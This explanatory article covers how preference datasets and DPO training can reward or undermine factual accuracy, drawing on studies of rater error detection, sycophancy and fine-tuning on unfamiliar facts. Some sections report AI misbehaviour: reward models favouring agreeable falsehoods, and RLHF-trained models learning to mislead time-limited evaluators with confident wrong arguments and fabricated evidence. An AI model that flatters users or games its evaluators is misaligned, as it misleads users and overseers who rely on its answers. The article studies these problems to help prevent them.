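# Building preference datasets that reward factual accuracy

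## What is a preference dataset, and what would it mean for one to reward accuracy?

A preference dataset is a collection of comparisons between texts. Developers use it to adjust how a language model answers, after the model has learned to predict text in general. Each entry, called a preference pair, consists of a prompt and two responses, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". The labels usually come from people or another model, and they record which response is better overall. The model being trained is called the policy, and it assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. Training on the pairs shifts probability towards responses like the chosen ones.

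A preference dataset rewards accuracy if the chosen response is the one whose claims are true. An example in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this takes more than a small change to the instructions for raters. The prompt asks for the capital of Australia. One response is "The capital of Australia is Sydney, its largest and most iconic city", and the other is "Canberra". The first is false, but it is fluent and confident, and raters may well prefer it.

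One reason to use comparisons instead of simply training a model on true text is that imitation can penalize a correct answer for its wording. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. A model that almost always answers "idk, probably Paris?" is almost always right, but it incurs a very high loss whenever the training text words the answer differently. A model that spreads its probability over many phrasings and many cities, including wrong ones, can incur a much lower loss. A comparison between two responses could in principle depend only on the city and not on the phrasing, but whether it does depends on how the two responses differ.

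### From pairs to a trained model

There are two common ways to train on pairs, and both start from the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcomes of paired comparisons. It supposes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of a rater preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their scores, $s_1 = r(x,y_1)$ and $s_2 = r(x,y_2)$:

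$$p(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2}} = \sigma(s_1 - s_2)$$

Here $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that the rater prefers $y_1$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 for $y_1$ gives about 0.88. The score reflects whatever qualities the raters' choices depend on, and nothing in the formula requires accuracy to be one of them.

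In the older method, developers train a separate reward model $r_\phi$, with parameters $\phi$, to supply the scores. They minimise the average of $-\log \sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the chosen response (the winner) and $y_l$ the rejected one (the loser). They then use reinforcement learning to train the policy to produce responses with high scores, with a penalty for drifting far from where it started.

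Direct preference optimization, or DPO, dispenses with the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, noticed that the best policy for the penalised problem has a known form. It is the starting policy with each response's probability multiplied by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, up to a constant that depends only on the prompt. Read backwards, this gives the score in terms of the policy. The constant cancels, because the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences, and what remains is a loss that a developer can compute from the policy directly:

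$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]\big)\big], \qquad \rho(y) = \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with parameters $\theta$, gives to response $y$. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, normally of the model before this training, so $\rho(y)$ is the change in the log-probability of $y$ due to training. The positive number $\beta$ sets how closely the policy must stay to that copy, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the pairs in the dataset. The loss falls as training raises the log-probability of $y_w$ relative to that of $y_l$.

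The first training step shows most plainly what a pair does. At that moment the policy and the reference are identical, so $\rho$ is zero for every response, and every pair enters with the same weight, $\sigma(0) = 1/2$. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, write out the gradient that results:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

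Training moves against the gradient, which pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. Each log-probability is a sum over all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the response, so training adjusts the response as a whole, and the loss doesn't mark which token made it true. If "Canberra" is chosen and the Sydney sentence is rejected, the training step favours the right city, but it also favours one-word answers over full sentences.

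A small enough training step guarantees that the average gap between chosen and rejected responses widens, but not that the chosen response becomes more probable or the rejected one less so. The two responses share the model's parameters, and often many of their words, so lowering the probability of one can also lower the other's. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) uses the term *likelihood displacement* for a chosen response losing probability while the loss keeps improving, and *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a fall in the probability of both responses as a frequent result of DPO. The lost probability may go to a third response that nobody has checked.

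*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a simplified policy whose preferences are a weighted sum of a response's features. If chosen responses are longer than rejected ones on average, the first training step increases the weight on length in proportion to the average difference. The same holds for politeness, formatting or any other feature with a nonzero average difference. A feature with no average difference can also gain weight if it correlates with one that matters. Both effects come from the make-up of the pairs, so collecting more pairs of the same kind does not remove them. The theory covers only the simplified policy, but the same mechanisms appeared in the paper's experiments with neural networks and large language models. A dataset in which the accurate response is always the shorter one will therefore train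 brevity along with accuracy.

### What accuracy is not

Accuracy, or factuality, is whether the claims in a response are true of the world. Several other properties often accompany accuracy, so people confuse them with it, and a dataset can reward any of them by mistake.

Faithfulness is agreement with a supplied document. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from factual correctness for questions that come with a short reference answer. Under a faithfulness rule, a response fails if it contains any claim that the reference does not support. Under a factual-correctness rule, it fails only if it contradicts the reference or makes a specific claim that is false. A response that adds a true claim to the reference answer therefore fails only the faithfulness rule. For example, if the reference is just "Canberra",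 then "Canberra, where the federal parliament sits" is accurate but unfaithful. A response can also be faithful but wrong, as when it repeats a travel guide's mistaken claim that Sydney is Australia's capital. The word "hallucination" is used for both kinds of failure. *HalluLens* (2025) reserves it for inconsistency with the user's input or the training data, so a model that repeats an error from its training data is inaccurate but not hallucinating.

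Honesty depends on what a model believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief and is made with the intent that the receiver accept it as true. It takes a model's belief to be the answer the model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pressures it to say otherwise. A model that believes Australia's capital is Sydney, and says so, is honest but inaccurate. Across 27 models, accuracy was strongly correlated with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall as compute increased (−0.60). Those models date from early 2025 or before, but the results show that accuracy can rise while honesty falls.

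A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 70% of the claims it holds with 70% confidence are true. A model that names ten capitals with 30% confidence in each and gets three right is perfectly calibrated, even though seven of its answers are wrong.

Ordinary preference labels are meant to measure general helpfulness. Chaduvula and colleagues gave their helpfulness judge a rubric that covers whether an answer addresses the question, is clear and complete, gives useful and relevant information, and has a logical structure. The rubric doesn't cover whether the answer is true, which they scored separately, so the Sydney sentence does fairly well on it.

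A dataset can treat such properties separately, but its designers then have to rank them. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), the rule for questions that the supplied context can answer compares two responses on whether they attempt an answer, then on faithfulness, correctness and completeness, in that order. The first difference decides the label. Because faithfulness comes before correctness, a correct answer that goes beyond the supplied context loses to an incorrect one that is faithful to it. A lawyer working from a case file may want this ordering, but it makes accuracy secondary to faithfulness.

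### Four kinds of pair

Suppose for the moment that every response is simply right or wrong. A pair then falls into one of four cases.

| Chosen | Rejected | Example | What the pair teaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | "Canberra" over "Sydney, its largest and most iconic city" | The true answer, plus any difference in style |
| Wrong | Right | The same two responses with the labels reversed | The false answer, at the expense of the true one |
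| Right | Right | "The capital is Canberra" over "Canberra" | Style or completeness; a true answer loses probability |
| Wrong | Wrong | "Melbourne" over "Vienna" | A false answer, though perhaps a less wrong one |

The pairs in the second row, where only the rejected response is factual, are obviously harmful, but they are easy to fix once each response has a factuality label. Chaduvula and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, label the responses, and they swapped the chosen and rejected responses in these pairs. In one test, they made this swap without changing the DPO loss. For Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, the share of answers that the judge scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality fell from 8.0% to 3.6%. For the smaller Qwen2-7B, it fell from 23.8% to 17.6%. Their full method also adds a term to the loss that requires a wider gap between the two responses when only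 the chosen one is factual, and treats the other pairs as standard DPO does.

Yamamoto and Kawahara found a setting in which preference pairs with two correct answers do harm. They trained a model on new documents, then built pairs with the reference answer as chosen and the model's own answer as rejected, hoping to suppress its mistakes. But the model already knew much of the material, and about two thirds of its rejected answers agreed with the reference on the facts. On those pairs, DPO penalized correct answers for their wording. Training on the pairs did not improve accuracy.

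A preference pair can also consist of two wrong answers, with the less wrong one preferred. In *Varying Shades of Wrong*, Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained models only on such pairs. The models then gave answers that were less wrong and sometimes correct, and their calibration improved overall. It is less clear whether to keep these pairs in a mixed dataset. Chaduvula and colleagues removed all 10,000 of them from a dataset of 45,000 pairs and concluded that keeping them gives better results. Without them, the share of low-scoring answers rose from 0.8% to 2.4% for Qwen2.5-14B. Across the five models tested, however, that share rose in three and fell in two, and the average factuality score was higher without these pairs in four. The pairs probably matter little in that setting.

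### Why long responses do not fit

The four cases assume that each response is either right or wrong, but most responses longer than a line are partly right and partly wrong. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that a sentence from the ChatGPT of that time contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported pieces. For example, a sample biography in Tian and colleagues opens by calling Yo-Yo Ma a flutist who was born in 1951 in Paris, which gets the city right but the instrument and year wrong.

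The usual solution is to split a response into atomic claims, which are short statements that each contain one piece of information and can be checked separately, such as "Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951" and "Yo-Yo Ma's birthplace is Paris". One biography might make 20 claims, 18 of them true, while another of the same person makes 6, all true. Under the labelling prompt of Chaduvula and colleagues, the judge must fail a response for any factual error, so the longer biography counts as wrong and the shorter one can count as right. DPO then trains the model against the whole longer biography, including its 18 true claims. A more lenient judge would pass both, and the label would then favour whichever biography reads better.

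Counting claims keeps more of the information, though checking 26 claims takes more work than glancing at two texts. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) uses $T$ for the number of claims in a response and $S$ for the number that the evidence supports. It defines factual precision as $P = S/T$ and detail level as $S$. The longer biography has a precision of 18/20, or 0.90, and a detail level of 18. The shorter one has a precision of 1.00 and a detail level of 6.

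Both numbers rest on simplifications. Every claim counts the same, so a wrong birth year weighs as much as a wrong profession. A response that declines to answer makes no claims, so it has no precision score. Min and colleagues chose to measure whether claims are supported by a source that users trust, in this case Wikipedia. Factual precision is therefore strictly a measure of faithfulness to that source, used as a proxy for accuracy, and the proxy occasionally fails. For example, their annotators marked the claim that Zamfir Arbore worked on the staff of *Românul* as unsupported because Wikipedia mentions it on the page for *Românul* but not on the page for Arbore.

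Even perfect counts don't settle which biography to mark as chosen, because the shorter one has higher precision and the longer one has a higher detail level. Small choices in the arithmetic can also matter. The reward in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) uses $S/(T+1)$ instead of $S/T$, only to avoid dividing by zero when a response makes no claims. With that change the two biographies tie, since the longer scores 18/21 and the shorter 6/7. A second term, $\log(1+S)$, then breaks the tie in favour of the longer one, by a margin that depends on the weight the developers give to detail.

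## Why is accuracy harder to capture in preference labels than general quality?

Raters have to check a response's claims to know how many are supported, and they often have only a few minutes to compare two responses. A false claim changes the label only if the rater notices it and counts it against the response. Clumsy wording affects labels more easily because raters notice it as they read.

### What raters notice

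In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) measured how much factual errors matter to an overall rating. They collected 900 responses to requests for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four language models wrote most of the responses, and the rest were reference texts from the source datasets. One group of crowdworkers marked each response for ten types of error: factual error, inconsistency with the request, self-contradiction, irrelevance, repetition, wrong formatting, refusal of a reasonable request, bad grammar or spelling, harmful content, and acting outside a chatbot's role. A different group scored the same responses from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important.

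A regression of the overall scores on the error marks then gave each type of error a weight, the expected fall in the score when that error is present. Refusals had the largest weight. Factual errors and inconsistencies had much smaller ones, so a response typically lost far less for getting a fact wrong than for declining to answer. Four types had a weight of zero, but they were the rarest, so this is only weak evidence that they don't affect the score.

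The crowdworkers agreed less about factual errors than about any other type of error. Agreement was 0.64 for factual errors and 0.94 for refusals, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Raters can spot a refusal just by reading the response, which usually isn't enough to spot a factual error. The instructions told them to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but at the rate they were paid, they had little time to do so. They earned £0.60 for each pair of responses, and median earnings were over £13 an hour, so a typical rater spent under three minutes checking two responses for every type of error on the list.

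Even when crowdworkers were asked to mark factual errors, their marks partly reflected other flaws in the response. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included responses that the same model had written for a different prompt. The crowdworkers correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors in them, although switching the prompt doesn't make a response's claims less true. Hosking and colleagues suspect that a bad first impression of the whole response makes raters expect errors of every kind.

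Their second study varied the tone. Five models wrote 1,500 new responses, some under a hidden instruction to sound cautious and uncertain, or authoritative and persuasive. Other instructions asked for simple or complex language. Crowdworkers marked the errors as before. To estimate the true error rates, Hosking and colleagues carefully labelled 300 of the responses themselves. The table leaves out responses that refused the request, and its last column divides the crowdworkers' error rate by the researchers' rate. If the 300 responses are typical, this ratio is the largest share of the errors that the crowdworkers could have caught.

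| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers' factual error rate | Careful factual error rate | Largest share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

Crowdworkers found the most errors in the cautious responses and the fewest in the assertive ones, but the other set of labels showed that the true order was the reverse. The cautious responses tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68. This could mean that raters like assertive responses or that good responses tend to sound assertive. In either case, a dataset built from such scores would reward assertiveness.

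These results come from 2023 models, and Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their own labels are not strictly unbiased. If they spread the 300 responses evenly over the five styles, each rate from the careful labels is based on about 60 responses, and the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is only two or three responses. The gap between the crowdworkers' labels and the careful ones is much larger and less likely to be due to chance. That gap also complicates the first study, because its regression used crowdworkers' marks. Factual errors may have had a low weight there partly because some raters didn't care about them and partly because others didn't notice them.

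### What checking costs

According to figures from *FActScore* that Tian and colleagues cite, professional fact-checkers needed about 9 minutes to check one model-written biography of a well-known person, and annotating 505 biographies cost about $2,000, or roughly $4 each. At that rate, checking both responses in a preference pair would take about 18 minutes and cost about $8, whereas Hosking's crowdworkers spent three minutes on a pair.

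The gap in difficulty between judging accuracy and judging general quality grows with the length of the response. A reader can usually judge style from the first few paragraphs, but a full accuracy check has to cover every claim, because any one of them can be false even when the others are true. For example, a biography can give the correct birthplace, schools and first job, then list a prize the person never won. The time needed for a full check therefore rises roughly in proportion to the number of claims.

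Raters with a fixed amount of time can check only some of the claims in a response. Suppose a response makes $T$ claims, one of which is false, and the rater checks $k$ of them at random. The chance of finding the false claim is $k/T$, so doubling the number of claims halves that chance. If the time per comparison stays the same, labels become less sensitive to accuracy as responses get longer.

### When a missed error becomes a rewarded one

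Missed errors would matter less if they only added noise, since a larger dataset would average it out. A simple model shows when they do something worse. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. One response in a pair is accurate and the other contains an error. A rater spots the error with probability $d$ and then picks the accurate response. Otherwise the rater goes by style, which favours the accurate response with probability $s$. The label is then right with probability

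$$p = d + (1-d)\,s$$

Suppose raters always prefer the accurate response when they spot the error in the other one, and prefer it with probability $s = 0.4$ when they miss the error, perhaps because the response with the error sounds more assertive. Let $p$ be the probability that a label favours the accurate response. If raters spot 30% of errors, then $p = 0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.4 = 0.58$, and most labels favour the accurate response. If they spot 10%, then $p = 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.46$, and most labels favour the response with the error. In the Bradley–Terry model, the score gap that fits these labels is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is about 0.32 in favour of the accurate response in the first case and 0.16 against it in the second. Collecting more pairs of the second kind makes the estimate of the gap more precise, but the gap still favours the response with the error.

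Setting $p = 1/2$ gives the break-even point:

$$d^* = \frac{1-2s}{2(1-s)} = \frac{0.2}{1.2} \approx 0.17$$

For a response with one false claim, this means checking at least one claim in six, such as three of 18 or ten of 60. The threshold depends heavily on style. With $s = 0.5$, catching any errors at all is enough, while with $s = 0.2$, raters must catch 37.5% of them.

Adding raters makes the label more reliable only if each rater is right more than half the time. If five raters judge each pair independently and the majority decides, a 0.58 chance of a correct label rises to 0.65, but a 0.46 chance falls to 0.43.

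The table above suggests that a detection rate below the 17% threshold is realistic. Crowdworkers caught at most 9% of the errors in assertive responses and 21% in those with no instruction. These shares are only loosely comparable to the threshold, because each mark combined the votes of several people and nobody measured $s$ for those responses.

The model also assumes that a rater who finds an error always acts on it. If the rater acts on it only with probability $w$, then $dw$ replaces $d$ in both formulas. A remedy can therefore target detection, the weight raters give to the errors they detect, or the style difference between the two responses.

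### Agreeable falsehoods

Style is most likely to favour the false response when the user already believes the falsehood. Researchers use the word *sycophancy* for responses that match a user's beliefs at the expense of the truth. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people preferred such responses in HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which Anthropic's crowdworkers compared pairs of responses. The researchers had GPT-4 compare the responses in 15,000 of the pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive, and then predicted the crowdworkers' choices from those features. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to win, other things being equal, and no single feature changed the probability by more than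 about six percentage points. These labels therefore reward both truth and agreement with the user, which conflict when the user is wrong.

In a second experiment on that conflict, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. Each prompt had a response that agreed persuasively, a response that corrected the user in a few words, and a response that corrected the user and explained why. The reward model used to train Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, preferred the false response to the short correction for 95% of the misconceptions. The explained correction was no more accurate than the short one, but the explanation was enough to make the reward model usually prefer it to the false response. For the hardest misconceptions, the reward model still preferred the false response 45% of the time.

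Five crowdworkers per pair also chose between the false response and the explained correction, without internet access. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. These crowdworkers were not the people who held the mistaken belief, which should have made them better judges than real users. But Sharma and colleagues had picked each false response as the best of 4,096 attempts according to another reward model. The results therefore measure how well raters resist falsehoods selected to please, which are rarer in an ordinary dataset.

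Newer work finds a weaker pattern in ordinary data. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that agreeing with a user isn't a fault when the user is right. They used a language model to grade 41,783 examples from three datasets on how far the responses agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. For each dataset, they took the share of comparisons in which the preferred response agreed with the user more than its rival did and subtracted the share in which it agreed less. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF and 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote between two models' answers, but only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which samples raters from five countries to study differences in values. In all three datasets, the two responses most often agreed with the user equally.

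Much of the gap came from cases where agreement was accurate. The gap was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena when the user made a valid factual claim. When the user was wrong about a moral or interpersonal matter, the gap was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, −2.3 in Community Alignment and 23.4 in Chatbot Arena. The 23.4-point gap may be partly because Chatbot Arena voters write the prompts, so they may be voting on corrections of their own claims.

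This weakens the idea that raters simply like flattery, but it doesn't make the data safe. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that when users in a dataset are mostly right, raters can have good reasons to prefer agreement, yet a model trained on their labels can still learn to agree in general. They recommend sorting the prompts by whether the user's claim is valid, and reweighting the data so that it doesn't push the model to agree when it should correct the user.

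### Training against the raters

The rate at which annotators catch errors in a model's current responses may not hold after further training, because training changes the responses. Preference labels can reward a model both for making fewer errors and for making errors that are harder to spot. Hosking and colleagues found a hint of the second effect. Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with online reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than other models with the same quality ratings. They call this finding preliminary because the models also differed in other ways.

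*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect directly. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older method that uses a reward model. In the question task, a version of Llama-2-7B chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to judge the answer and could consult the passage. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, far more than most people can read in that time. The correct answers came from people who had no time limit. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own tests.

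The rewards imitated human judgment. For the questions, one reward model was trained on Chatbot Arena votes and another on people's judgments of similar arguments. For programming, code earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study found that evaluators mostly wrote simple tests. The evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which.

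| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, judgments of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings, while correctness barely changed. With the second reward model, the evaluators did worse than chance. The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and fabricated more convincing evidence. One invented a quotation with economic statistics, and an evaluator cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for correct answers, correctness improved and the evaluators were misled far less often.

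Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) challenge this experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and found that it cut the passages to 482 tokens before the policy saw them. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models saw no passage at all. A policy trained under these conditions can't learn to answer correctly, so it can earn more reward only by making its answers sound correct.

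Chandna and colleagues reran the question task with the Chatbot Arena reward. They gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and added a prompt to reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%, which is chance. When they cut the passages off again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full passage accounts for most of the improvement. They didn't repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two settings, although they found that about a third of the prompts in the programming task were also cut off.

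In a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues replied that such cuts are common in popular training software. They had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article.

The reply is partly persuasive about raters, but the critique is right about the main claim. An experiment in which the policy usually lacks the information to answer correctly is weak evidence of how often ordinary training produces misleading models. The dispute doesn't affect the evaluators' results before training, which should still worry anyone who collects labels. Even with the evidence on their screens and a bonus for being right, evaluators approved over 40% of the wrong answers. More encouragingly, in the rerun, a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena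 votes, which are judgments of general quality, still pushed the policy towards correct answers once it had access to the passage.

### Does a separate score for correctness help?

Asking raters to score correctness separately is meant to keep a fluent style from outweighing an error they have found, but the separate score can add little information beyond the helpfulness score. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a public NVIDIA dataset in which at least three raters scored each response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Across the 21,362 responses in the finished dataset, the correlation between correctness and helpfulness was 0.943, up from 0.853 in the first HelpSteer dataset. Squaring 0.943 gives 0.89, so the helpfulness scores account for about 89% of the variation in correctness scores.

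This looks like the opposite of Hosking's result, where factual errors hardly moved the overall score. Wang, Dong and colleagues suggest that the newer responses, which came from stronger models, were nearly all coherent, so correctness was the main remaining difference between them. Consistent with this, the correlation of helpfulness with coherence fell from 0.63 to 0.50 between the two datasets, and with verbosity from 0.26 to 0.06. But the same raters gave all five scores, so a general impression could have carried over from one score to another, as seems to have happened with Hosking's misplaced responses. An independent check of the claims could distinguish between these explanations, but in either case an error that the raters missed leaves both the helpfulness and correctness scores too high.

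The preference labels for the same responses add little further information. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), raters chose the better response after scoring both, and the strength of their preference had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores. Developers will therefore get many of the same labels whether they build pairs from the preferences, the helpfulness scores or the correctness scores.

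Asking raters about errors first seems to change their overall judgments. Hosking and colleagues also collected overall scores from the crowdworkers who had just marked the ten types of error. For almost every type, those scores correlated more strongly with the errors than did scores from people who had seen no list. In the model above, asking about errors first raises $w$, the weight that raters give to errors they find. It raises $d$ only if it also makes them look harder for errors.

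UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset from 2023, includes a separate truthfulness score, but GPT-4 supplied its labels. Using GPT-4 avoids the limits of a human rater's pay and patience but introduces GPT-4's own errors. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) notes that GPT-4 also tends to prefer its own responses and those of models trained to respond similarly.

Their own dataset has over 40,000 pairs and goes back to human raters, who gave a single overall preference with a short written reason. Raters of scientific questions needed a relevant degree. The instructions encouraged all raters to search the internet, for example to check claims, and prohibited them from using language models. Searching can raise $d$, and giving raters the relevant sources could raise it further, but raters who are only encouraged to search may skip it to get to the next task.

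Cleaning the labels may also undo some of the benefit. Three to five people judged each pair, and HelpSteer3-Preference keeps the three judgments that agree most, or drops the pair if even those three differ too much. This removes careless raters, and agreement in the finished dataset is high. But suppose four of five raters prefer the more polished response, while the fifth looks up a claim in it, finds it false and strongly prefers the other response. The procedure discards the fifth rater's judgment as the outlier.

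## Should the accurate response come from the model itself or from a better-informed source?

A preference label only ranks the responses in a pair, so at least one of them must be accurate for the label to reward accuracy. Developers can sample several answers from the model being trained and keep the most accurate one. They can also give that model retrieved documents to write from, ask a stronger model, pay people to write answers, or use reference answers where they exist. In a 2024 experiment, training on responses from better-informed sources made a model much less accurate, even though those sources make fewer errors.

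### FLAME's pilot study

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) had Llama-2 7B, a small open model from 2023, write biographies of 495 people. For each person, they sampled ten biographies from the model alone and ten more with Wikipedia passages added to the prompt. They then trained copies of the model on these texts and tested each copy, without passages, on 183 other people. The FActScore in the table is the average factual precision against Wikipedia, in percent.

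| Model | Training data | FActScore | Supported claims | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Original, with retrieved passages | None | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Fine-tuned | Its own biographies | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Fine-tuned | Retrieval-based biographies | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO | Its own biographies, higher FActScore chosen | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO | Retrieval-based chosen, its own rejected | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

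Retrieval raised the original model's FActScore from 39.1 to 55.4, so the retrieval-based biographies were more accurate. But supervised fine-tuning on them, which trains a model to imitate texts without using rejected responses, gave a score of 35.7, slightly worse than the 37.9 from fine-tuning on biographies the model wrote without retrieval.

DPO made the difference much larger. For the self-generated dataset, Lin and colleagues formed all 45 possible pairs from the ten biographies the model wrote of each person, and marked the biography with the higher FActScore in each pair as chosen. The model trained on these pairs scored 41.6 and made 20.7 errors per biography, the best result without retrieval. For the other dataset, they marked retrieval-based biographies as chosen and the model's own as rejected. The model trained on those pairs scored 23.5 and made 34.9 errors per biography.

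It also made about 48 claims per biography, compared with about 36 for the original model and 35 for the model with passages, so it had done more than copy the amount of detail in the chosen responses. Fewer of its claims were supported.

### Does training on unknown facts teach a model to invent?

Lin and colleagues think the likely cause is that the retrieval-based biographies contained facts the model hadn't learned, so training on them made it more likely to make claims unsupported by what it had learned. Suppose a chosen biography says that an obscure botanist was born in Graz. If nothing the model has learned connects this botanist with Graz, training can still make the sentence more probable by making the model more likely to name a birthplace for any obscure person. When a user later asks about someone else and there is no passage to copy from, the model names a town anyway.

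*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on short factual questions with PaLM 2-S, a Google model. To estimate what the model knew, the researchers sampled 170 answers to each question and counted a fact as unknown if none was correct. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

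The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on held-out questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes over the data, the unknown facts did almost no harm, and deleting them barely changed the result. After 50 passes the model had memorized everything, and its accuracy on other questions had fallen. The fall was larger for datasets with more unknown facts. A linear formula fitted the test accuracy, in percent, well:

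$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the size of the dataset, and $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far. If half the dataset is unknown, learning that half lowers accuracy by about four points. This matches the measured fall for such a dataset, from 43.0% to 38.8%.

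The damage extended to kinds of question absent from the training data. Training a model on the locations of unfamiliar places, for example, could cause errors about who founded a company. The damage also reached facts that the model had reliably answered correctly before. In a model fine-tuned only on unknown facts, accuracy on these fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes. This looks more like a general tendency to guess than confusion about particular facts.

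Gekhman and colleagues studied only one model and short answers, and left DPO for future work. Their results also suggest that brief training should do only mild harm. *FLAME* fine-tunes for 500 steps of 32 examples, or about three passes over the 4,950 biographies. Such brief training is consistent with the small drop from fine-tuning on retrieval-based text, but it doesn't explain the collapse under DPO.

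Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, give a more specific account of what a model learns from such examples. The model can't easily learn the right answer to each unfamiliar question, but it can reduce its loss by learning what answers to such questions tend to look like. It then gives that kind of answer to any unfamiliar question.

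They tested this on Llama-2 7B with multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A to D, while the answers to unfamiliar ones were always B or C. On unfamiliar test questions, the trained model's guesses approached an even split between B and C. In a trivia task, they labelled the unfamiliar training questions "I don't know", and the model gave that response more often as the test questions became less familiar. When they put the same number of "I don't know" labels on random questions instead, how often the model gave that response no longer depended on familiarity. By this account, training on a dataset that rewards full, confident biographies of obscure people teaches the model to write them whether or not they are true.

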